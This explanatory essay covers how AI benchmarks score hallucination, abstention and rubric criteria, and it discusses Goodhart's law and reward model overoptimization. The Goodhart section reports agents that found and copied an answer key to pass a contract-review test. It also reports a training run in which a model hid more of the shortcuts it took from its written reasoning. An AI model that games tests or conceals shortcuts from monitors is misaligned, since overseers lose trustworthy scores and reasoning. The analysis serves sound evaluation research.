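Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, rather than using the net score. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and abstains on the other 30%. It answers wrongly on half of the questions it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 50% and the two components contribute 4.0 + 2.5 = 6.5 points to the index. An update then makes it guess whenever it would have abstained, and a tenth of the guesses are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 43%, but the hallucination rate rises to 100% because the model no longer abstains.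 The two components now contribute 4.3 points, though a developer who reported only accuracy could present the update as progress.

The contribution would stay at 6.5 points only if 83% of the guesses were right. If the model guessed on only a few of the questions it used to decline, about 59% would be enough. The threshold varies because the hallucination rate's denominator shrinks as accuracy rises, so the index has no single confidence level above which answering improves the score.

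The table compares results from around the test's launch in November 2025, the most recent period with complete figures for several well-known models. The net scores of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.1 are calculated from the other published figures. The last column uses the current index weights.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index points |
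|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 1 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | −6 | 5.3 |

Among these five models, the more accurate ones had higher hallucination rates, apart from the tie between GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini has the highest net score because it answered far more questions correctly than the others, but Opus 4.1 would contribute more to the index. Haiku 4.5 would contribute more than GPT-5 despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly. Lower accuracy doesn't always come with fewer hallucinations, though. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Haiku 4.5 but hallucinated more.

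Newer models also rank differently by accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%, on the original questions, which it replaced in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra was less accurate but had the best net score, 44 against Claude Fable 5.1's 43, so it must have given fewer wrong answers. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The models with the next lowest rates, 12% and 13%, were also outside the top three for accuracy.

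In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between Argon and Astra is worth about 2.8 points on the index. Opus 5.5 ranked first on the index in October despite its 50% hallucination rate.

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which lowered most models' net scores. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but does not change its hallucination rate, because that rate ignores correct answers. A reader comparing the two versions could conclude that a model had lost knowledge but was no more prone to hallucinate, even though the model had not changed.

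### A fourfold penalty for retrieval systems

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial systems that search a set of documents and write an answer from what they find. They tested each system three times on 1,000 factual questions, using the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none and a wrong answer lost four, so answering raised the expected score only above 80% confidence.

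For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to see whether the systems would decline to answer, and deducted four points for any answer, even a correct one.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Penalised score | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
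| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 16.7% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's system had the highest penalised score. An update that made OpenAI's system answer as freely as Gemini could therefore raise its accuracy while lowering its penalised score.

Much of OpenAI's lead comes from the special rule for the 18 questions. Gemini answered them correctly in 33 of 54 trials, presumably from what the underlying model had learned in training, and lost four points each time. If those answers had earned a point as usual, the lead would have shrunk from 0.069 to about 0.024. According to do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI led at every penalty they tried, from one to nine, but without the special rule Gemini would have led at any penalty below about two. Even with the rule, OpenAI's lead narrowly missed statistical significance.

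The special rule makes sense for a law firm that wants answers only from its own files, but not for a user who just wants the right answer. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which gives them an interest in a metric that rewards abstaining. Their product still came last on the penalised score because it declined many questions that the documents could answer. When it answered, it was right 97.5% of the time, about as often as its competitors.

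### Changing the score and changing the behaviour

The researchers applied the fourfold penalty after the three retrieval systems had answered, so it changed the systems' ranking but none of their answers. A new scoring rule can make models abstain more only if it changes their answers when included in the prompt, or if developers use it in training or in choosing which version to release.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether stating the penalty is enough. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from three tests. In the prompts, they told the models that a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. A control prompt allowed abstention without mentioning a penalty.

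The models gave about 70,000 answers on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions, and never abstained under any of the five conditions. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, depending on the model and the condition. With a penalty of 100 points for each wrong answer, a model that was wrong 6% of the time would average about −5 points per question, while one that always abstained would score zero.

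On school mathematics problems, abstentions were almost as rare. For one problem about two people's salaries, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that a mistake would lose five points. It drafted "I don't know" as the safest response, but then gave a wrong figure.

Stating the penalty did have some effect on GPQA, the hardest of the three tests. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% in the control condition to 20.8% with the largest penalty, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The paper's suggestion that prompts can't override training is therefore too strong, even for these models, and newer ones may respond differently.

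Training had a larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems, using a different penalty for wrong answers for each copy. The table shows three copies, and its last three columns give the score each would earn per 100 questions under different evaluation penalties.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 |
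|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.5 | 77.0 | −25.9 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

A one-point penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A conventional leaderboard would still rank the copy that learned to abstain below the one that didn't.

A different kind of reward can also teach a model to abstain. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B one point if its response contradicted nothing in a set of retrieved web documents, and zero otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned the full point. Before this training, the model rarely abstained even when the prompt asked it to. Afterwards, its share of wrong answers to short factual questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The reward was still all-or-nothing,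 so the problem with ordinary tests is that an abstention gets the lower score, not that there are only two possible scores.

These experiments show that penalties for wrong answers or credit for abstaining can change models' behaviour when developers train on them. They are only indirect evidence for Kalai and colleagues' larger claim that reforming public benchmarks would reduce hallucination, which also depends on developers training their models to do well on the reformed benchmarks.

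### Objections to a fixed penalty

The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong guess does little harm when someone is brainstorming titles for a talk, but it could be disastrous when a doctor is checking a dose. In the mathematics experiment, each of the three copies comes first under the penalty it trained with, so a leaderboard with a fixed penalty would suit one kind of user better than the others.

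Kalai and colleagues accept that no test can match the harms in every application, which is another reason they want to state the threshold and vary it. But so far, training one model to adapt to different penalties has worked poorly. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in each prompt, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained copies.

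A single penalty also applies equally to all mistakes, so a date that is wrong by one day loses as many points as an invented court case. For long answers, which may contain many claims, designers may instead need rubrics that can cancel an answer's credit for a serious falsehood.

The opposite worry is that a model can earn credit by abstaining too often. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible. Its net score on AA-Omniscience would also be zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. With the current index weights, it would earn 5 points, slightly more than GPT-5 in the table above. Jackson and colleagues regard the problem as rare in practice, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. But those models' developers hadn't yet had a chance to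 train for the test. In one experiment on logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a training penalty of 20 points led the model to abstain on everything.

The index can even penalise a model for learning. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 67% and net score of 43 imply that it answered about 24% of the original questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 73%. Suppose an update taught it the answers to another 3% of the questions that it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 70%, adding 0.3 points to the index at the current weights. But its hallucination rate would rise to about 80%, because the same wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, and this would lower the index by slightly more than 0.3 points. Such a penalty is unlikely to be common, because an update that teaches a model new facts usually corrects some wrong answers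 too, and the effect is weaker on the current, harder questions. The net score doesn't have this problem, because each newly correct answer raises it.

A designer can detect excessive abstention by running the same questions twice, once allowing the model to decline and once requiring its best guess. Chen and colleagues did this and found that their model's accuracy on required guesses was largely unchanged, so it had learned to withhold doubtful answers without losing much knowledge.

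## How rubrics give, withhold and cancel credit

Designers of tests with long answers usually replace a fixed penalty for mistakes with a rubric. They decide how many points each criterion is worth, whether an answer that meets only some criteria earns anything, and whether any failure is serious enough to cancel the points earned on other criteria. Two designers who agree on what a good answer should contain can still make these choices differently and so disagree about whether a new model is better.

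### The arithmetic of HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, is a good example of the full calculation. As Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. Each conversation has its own rubric, and together the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. The physicians gave every criterion a value between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things that an answer should not do. A judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score for the conversation is

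score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, and the rubric (invented here) has five criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the right dose for the child's weight | 10 |
| Lists the symptoms that need urgent care | 7 |
| Warns against combining products that contain paracetamol | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 3 |
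| Suggests aspirin, which is unsafe for children, as an alternative | −8 |

An answer that meets the first three criteria but also suggests aspirin earns 14 of 25 points, or 56%. An update that made the model stop suggesting aspirin would raise the score to 88%, while one that only made the language plainer would raise it to 68%. Because the negative points don't count towards the maximum, an answer that only suggested aspirin would score −32%. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and reports a negative average as zero.

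Negative criteria let a designer match the penalty to the harm, but they cover only the mistakes the physicians thought of. If the model invented a study to support the right dose, it would lose no points unless a criterion penalized invented studies.

The value of a criterion also depends on what else is in the rubric. Ten points for the right dose are 40% of the total here, but would be 10% in a rubric with 100 positive points. Adding fifteen sensible criteria therefore makes the right dose count for less of the score, even though it still earns ten points.

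Longer answers tend to meet more positive criteria, so a model can gain by adding material that the user didn't need. For this reason, Artificial Analysis now reports a length-adjusted HealthBench score, separately from its main index. Suppose an adjustment deducted one percentage point for every 100 words beyond 300. If an update raised the unadjusted score from 60% to 63% by lengthening the average answer from 300 words to 800, the adjusted score would fall from 60% to 58%. This adjustment would penalise useful detail as much as padding, so it too has to be set with a particular reader in mind.

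### When a heading outweighs the right answer

Many rubrics give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can rank a wrong answer first. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but has no heading or friendly closing. Another names the wrong city but has both. If the rubric has one criterion for each feature, the right answer scores 33% and the wrong one 67%. A developer could gain twice as much by training the model to add headings and friendly closings as by training it to name the right capital. The right answer ranks first only if accuracy has more than half of the total weight.

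Overlapping criteria can give an answer credit more than once for the same thing. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one answer explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, while a less informative answer makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. If the rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for the recommendation, the informative answer scores 40% and the other 60%. Merging the three overlapping criteria into one would change the scores to 67% and 33%.

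Yang and colleagues propose setting the weights by comparing criteria in pairs. A language model compares each pair twice, once in each order, and picks the more important criterion each time. If its two choices conflict, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise the preferred criterion should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. The method puts these ratios in a matrix and uses the matrix's principal eigenvector as the weights. These weights reproduce the ratios exactly if the ratios are consistent with each other, and are otherwise a compromise between them.

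In the Paris example, suppose the model ranks accuracy above the heading and the closing, which it ranks equally, and α is 3. The weights are then 60%, 20% and 20%, and the right answer wins by 60% to 40%. If the model instead ranked accuracy above the heading, the heading above the closing, and the closing above accuracy, all three weights would be equal and the wrong answer would win again. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how inconsistent the ratios are and have the model redo its comparisons if the inconsistency exceeds a set limit.

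Their weights predicted people's preferences better than uniform weights did on six collections of paired answers, but the method doesn't rule out either problem. With one essential criterion and n equally minor ones, the essential criterion has a weight of α/(α + n). If α is 3, four minor criteria can together outweigh it. Overlapping criteria can also keep their full weight if the model rates them as equally important. In the example about longer hours, if the model rated all five criteria equally, the recommendation would still earn credit three times. Merging the duplicates is more reliable.

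### How much of a score survives a serious failure

A designer can check for misplaced weight before any model takes the test. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure called failure score retention. A panel of five votes on whether each criterion is essential, and a criterion counts as core if at least three members say yes. Failure score retention is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If every weight is positive, it is

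1 − (smallest weight of any core criterion / total weight)

One example is a memo on whether to freeze a project. A badly weighted rubric gives five points each for the right filename, the correct error figure and clear headings, but only one for the right recommendation. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better rubric gives five points for the recommendation, three for the figure and one for the filename, so the same memo scores 4 of 9, or 44%.

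Across 60 rubrics that people wrote for GDPval and Terminal-Bench, mean retention was 0.950, so on average a model could fail the lowest-weighted core criterion and lose only 5% of the score. Long rubrics have high retention however well the weights are chosen. Twenty equally weighted core criteria, for example, give exactly 0.95, so a high mean doesn't by itself show that the weights were badly chosen.

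Aich and colleagues also found that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could check gave more points for criteria that fewer panel members considered essential. But GPT-5.5 played all five panel members, so the finding is a disagreement between human experts and a language model. In some cases the experts may have been right.

Bad weighting is one of nine kinds of rubric failure in their classification. The first three in the table make scores unreliable, and the others make them less valid.

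| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Points for a "clear" summary, with no standard of clarity |
| Ungrounded verification | Points for correct invoice totals, with no totals to check against |
| Non-atomic criteria | One ten-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
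| Rigid criteria | Only one software library earns credit, although others would work |
| Redundant criteria | Three separate items for clear writing |
| Hackable criteria | Points for ten advantages and ten drawbacks, relevant or not |
| Misaligned criteria | Points for academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | A correct filename earns more than a correct recommendation |

To test whether measurements could identify these failures, Aich and colleagues damaged the 60 rubrics in known ways. A simple classifier using 17 measurements correctly identified which of eight failures a rubric had 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics. The classifier had an advantage because it could use the difference between each damaged rubric and its original. When the researchers changed only the weights, 16 of the 17 measurements stayed the same.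 A designer can therefore review the wording of every criterion and still miss a badly weighted rubric.

### Who sets the criteria, and how far they agree

Experts also find it hard to agree on a rubric. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Bankers wrote the rubrics, which average 150 pass/fail criteria per task, and weighted each criterion 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). At least four bankers worked on each task.

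At first, different bankers noticed different flaws in the same work, and their committees wrote inconsistent rubrics for similar tasks. Lau and colleagues then gave them draft criteria written by a language model, templates for common tasks and target weights for six categories. They based the weights on senior bankers' views, with technical correctness weighted most heavily. The finished rubrics are more consistent partly because their writers started from the same drafts.

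Two bankers separately applied the finished rubrics to models' work on 13 tasks and gave the same verdict on 84.6% of 1,356 criteria. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and is 1 when two people always agree, was 0.69. Experts can therefore apply detailed criteria fairly consistently, though they might still choose different criteria or weights. When bankers rated whole pieces of work instead, they agreed well below 50% of the time in cases where one of them had given a favourable rating.

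Rubrics can also catch flaws that experts overlook. Some bankers compared two AI models' work side by side, and many later admitted they had not checked whether the key spreadsheet values were formulas. A spreadsheet with typed-in numbers can look fine, but those numbers will not update when somebody changes the purchase price.

### Partial credit, all criteria or a gate

BankerToolBench gives partial credit, so its score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. With 150 criteria, even a critical failure lowers the score only slightly. If the average weight in a rubric were 4, a critical criterion would be worth 10 of 600 points, and an answer that failed it could still score 98%.

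GDP.pdf, the Intelligence Index's test on long documents, uses the opposite rule. An answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task.

A gate is a compromise between these rules because failing one particular condition sets the score to zero, while other failures lose only their own points. AutomationBench-AA checks the state of simulated business apps after an agent has worked in them. Some checks are objectives the agent has to achieve, and others are guardrails, which hold at the start and must not be broken by the agent. If the agent breaks any guardrail, it scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software, has blocking checks that work the same way.

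Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs outside the index, combines the all-criteria rule with a gate. Three judges assess each task, and the task's score is the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion. The gate reduces the score to zero if the work contains any material hallucination. This matters when a document meets every criterion but contains a falsehood that none of the criteria cover, such as an invented precedent on a side issue.

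The table applies the three rules to the same hypothetical legal memo. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the memo must not contain an invented court case. Under the gate rule, failing that criterion cancels all credit. The original memo contains an invented case and lacks a summary.

| Version of the memo | Criteria met | Partial credit | All criteria | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
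| Original | 8 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Update A adds the summary | 9 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Update B removes the invented case | 9 | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Update C does both | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update D removes the invented case and four required sections | 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

With partial credit, adding the summary raises the score as much as removing the invented case does. With the gate, only removing the case raises the score, and under the all-criteria rule neither change does so alone. Update D lowers the score by 30 points with partial credit, leaves it unchanged under the all-criteria rule and raises it by 50 points with the gate. A lawyer who checks every citation might prefer the original memo to D, while one who planned to file the memo unchecked should prefer D.

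Gates can also lower an agent's score when it becomes bolder. Suppose an agent achieves 60% of its objectives and breaks a guardrail in 10% of tasks, and the gate cancels all credit for those tasks. If achieving objectives and breaking guardrails are unrelated, the agent scores 54%. An update that raised the share of objectives achieved to 66% but doubled the rate of broken guardrails would lower the score to 52.8%.

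Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, measured the effect of a gate on real answers. They gave 70 consulting tasks to three research agents. Half of each score came from task-specific pass/fail checks, and the other half from an expert's marks of 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as data integrity and analytical rigour. The gate cancelled the whole score if the answer got a 0 on any criterion.

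| Agent | Mean without the gate | Mean with the gate | Answers cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 of 70 |

The order stayed the same, but the gap between o3 and Claude grew from 11 points to 23. The gate hardly affected o3's score because the seven o3 answers it cancelled had failed all five criteria and were already worth almost nothing. The 29 Claude answers it cancelled had averaged about 28 points each. Claude's zeros were most often for data integrity, where experts found invented or badly misstated facts.

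Without the gate, raising one of those marks from 0 to 1 would add 3.3 points to an answer's score. With the gate, it would also restore the answer's other points if that mark was its only zero. A developer working on Claude would therefore have much more reason to reduce fabrication if the gated score were the main metric.

Asthana and colleagues also applied an even stricter rule, which removed nearly all the difference between the agents. An answer was acceptable only if it had no zeros, averaged at least 2.5 on the five criteria and passed at least 80% of the checks. Under this rule, o3 succeeded on 15.7% of tasks and the other two agents on 12.9% each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

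BankerToolBench shows the same loss of information. GPT-5.4 earned about 58% of the available points, Claude Opus 4.6 about 53% and Grok 4 about 31%. But GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks, and the other two on 1% each. If the benchmark reported only this second measure, an update that took a model from Grok 4's level to Claude's would hardly show. The second measure may still be the right one for a bank deciding whether to send work out unchecked, and bankers considered none of the models' work ready to send as it was.

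Strict rules can also exaggerate small gains, as exact match does. If each GDP.pdf task had 13 independent, equally difficult criteria, GPT-6 Astra's five-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would mean that it met only about one percentage point more of the criteria.

Judges' mistakes also matter more under strict rules. The automated judge in BankerToolBench agreed with the bankers' final verdict on 88.2% of criteria, more often than the two bankers agreed with each other. However, it wrongly failed about 6.7% of the criteria that the work met. With partial credit, each such mistake loses the credit for only one criterion. But if a task had ten critical criteria that must all be met, and the judge's mistakes were independent, work that met all ten would pass only about half the time. Designers who use gates therefore need to keep them few, and ideally choose ones that a program can check, as in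 AutomationBench-AA.

Some gates have little or no effect on the results. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had models rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and gave a zero to any file that didn't open, didn't render or had more than one slide. All 10,000 files passed. It also capped the score at 50 out of 100 if a model just pasted in a picture of the figure, but only two files triggered the cap. Such rules may still be worth having, since without them a developer could gain from taking the shortcut.

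### Ranking models and judging an update

Designers often defend their weights by showing that other weights give a similar ranking. Lau and colleagues recalculated the BankerToolBench ranking of nine models with three other sets of weights, including equal ones, and then with the weight of each of the six categories tripled in turn. GPT-5.4 always came first, and the only models that ever swapped places were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, whose original scores were 53.6% and 53.2%. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, never fell below 0.944, its value when one of the 36 pairs of models is reversed.

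Equal weights hardly mattered here, although they put a wrong answer first in the Paris example. That example had one question and three criteria, whereas BankerToolBench has about 15,000 criteria, and the nine models' scores ranged from about 29% to 58%. A model that is well ahead on most kinds of criteria will stay ahead under any reasonable set of weights.

Successive versions of a model usually get similar scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about one point higher than Opus 4.5 on BankerToolBench, which is within the typical variation between repeated runs. It gained about three points on client and marketing materials and lost 0.3 on financial modelling, so the direction of the change depends on which work a bank cares about. A stable overall ranking doesn't show whether this update was an improvement.

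ReFigBench's rubric gives 20 points for accurate text, 30 for the figure's structure, 15 for layout, 25 for editability and 10 for visual detail. Fan and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. They tested each combination both writing code for the slide directly and using a specialised PowerPoint workflow. Switching workflows isn't a model update, but it raises the same question of whether a change helped.

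They then recalculated every score with twelve sets of weights. Each new ranking of the ten setups had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. The table shows five of the twelve sets, along with the effect of the specialised workflow on two models.

| Weight of editability | Correlation with the original ranking | Effect on MiniMax-M3 | Effect on GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | +3.29 | +6.97 |
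| 15 | 0.988 | +1.34 | +4.69 |
| 25 (original) | 1.000 | +0.04 | +3.16 |
| 35 | 0.964 | −1.26 | +1.64 |
| 40 | 0.952 | −1.91 | +0.88 |

For MiniMax-M3, the specialised workflow is a clear improvement if editability has a weight of 15 and a clear decline if it has a weight of 35. The component scores explain why. The workflow lowered editability by 2.43 of its 25 points, or 9.7%, and raised the other four components by a total of 2.47 of their 75 points, or 3.3%. If editability has a weight of w and the others share the rest in their original proportions, the effect is

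0.033(100 − w) − 0.097w

With unrounded figures, this is zero when w is 25.3, almost exactly the weight that Fan and colleagues had chosen.

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten setups lowers the ranking correlation only from 1 to 0.988. But if those neighbours are the same model before and after a change, the swap reverses the verdict on whether the change was an improvement.

The verdict was less sensitive to the weights for the other four combinations. The effect on GPT-5.5 in Codex stayed positive until editability was worth 45.8 points. The same model in Claude Code did worse with the specialised workflow unless editability was worth less than 7.2 points. MiniMax-M3 is therefore the exception in this study, but finding this required calculating the effect of the weights on each change separately.

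In blind comparisons, people preferred the specialised workflow's slides in four of the five combinations, including two, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5, where the rubric score had fallen. The specialised workflow usually drew arrows as loose shapes, which look right but don't stay attached when someone moves a box. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to show the slide, but anyone who needs to revise the figure has to reconnect the arrows by hand.

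## Why a score and the quality it stands for separate under optimisation

A score that tracks quality well across existing models may track it badly once developers train models to raise the score. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reworded this into the familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern popularised his wording, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

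For a benchmark, the pressure comes from anything a developer does to raise the score, such as releasing the highest-scoring of several versions or training on the score itself. The familiar wording doesn't explain why or how soon the score and the quality separate, or whether quality falls or just rises more slowly than the score.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The examples in the table are invented.

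| Form | What goes wrong | Example from evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing lucky errors | A developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the top scorer, which was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Longer answers are better up to 500 words, but a judge goes on preferring them at 3,000 |
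| Causal | The developer changes something that accompanies quality without producing it | Careful answers tend to have headings, so the developer trains the model to add headings |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | An agent finds the answer key and copies it |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real instance of the last example. Agents that reviewed contracts could read files on the computer where the test ran. They found saved results from earlier runs, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. With the same instructions but no file access, agents passed 68.1%. Because of a drafting mistake, one case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation. No agent would do that by analysing the contract honestly, so the perfect score revealed the copying.

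The mechanism at work is usually harder to identify. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that a rising score with falling quality is only a symptom, and that assigning it to one of the four forms requires evidence of the mechanism.

An accident at Google provides some evidence for the causal form. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the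 penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Anyone who measured shortcuts by counting mentions would have recorded a large improvement. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

### How much of a winner's lead is error

The regressional form is the only one of the four with a simple formula. Suppose a model's score is M = Q + E, where Q is its quality and E is an independent error that averages zero. Both are normally distributed, and the average quality is μ. Let

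β = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of Q and M is just Var(Q), and the variance of M is Var(Q) + Var(E). It follows that Q − βM has zero covariance with M. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so knowing a model's score doesn't change what we should expect Q − βM to be. The expected quality of a model that scores m is therefore

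μ + β(m − μ)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a slightly more general version. If quality and error have equal variances, β is one half, so half of the winner's lead over the average is error.

Suppose a developer privately tests ten versions of a model, and quality and measurement error each vary across versions with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top-scoring version will score about 4.4 points above the mean, but its quality will be only about 2.2 points above it. If the developer retested that version with new errors, its score would typically fall by about 2.2 points.

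β is lower when the versions are similar in quality, as successive snapshots from one training run often are. If their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points and the error is unchanged, β is about 6%, so almost all of the winner's lead is due to luck.

Under these assumptions, the regressional form makes a gain look larger than it is, but choosing a higher score never lowers expected quality. Testing 100 versions instead of ten would still produce a better winner on average, with a lead in quality of about 3.5 points instead of 2.2.

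The result changes if very large errors are more common than very high quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the score and the quality can then be negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose a model's answers have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A judge scores them perfectly, except that each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a phrase that makes the judge award 100. The top scorer of ten answers has an expected quality of about 65, and the top scorer of 100 has about 73. With 1,000 answers, the expected quality falls to about 62. With 10,000 it is 50, no better than picking at random, because the top scorer almost always contains the phrase.

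### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall in 2022. They studied reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that the models give higher scores to answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human choices would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true quality. This model chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

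They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answer that the proxy scores highly. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

To put the amount of optimisation on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R, measured from its starting level, is

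- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one in the previous formula. The constant α determines how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and β determines how strongly it bends down later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

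Suppose the gold reward peaks when the proxy picks the best of 19 answers, a divergence of about 2. It would return to its starting level at a divergence of 8, or picking the best of about 8,100. A developer who did this would get an answer no better than the model's first attempt, but with a far higher proxy score. The formula also held over a wide range in real experiments. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

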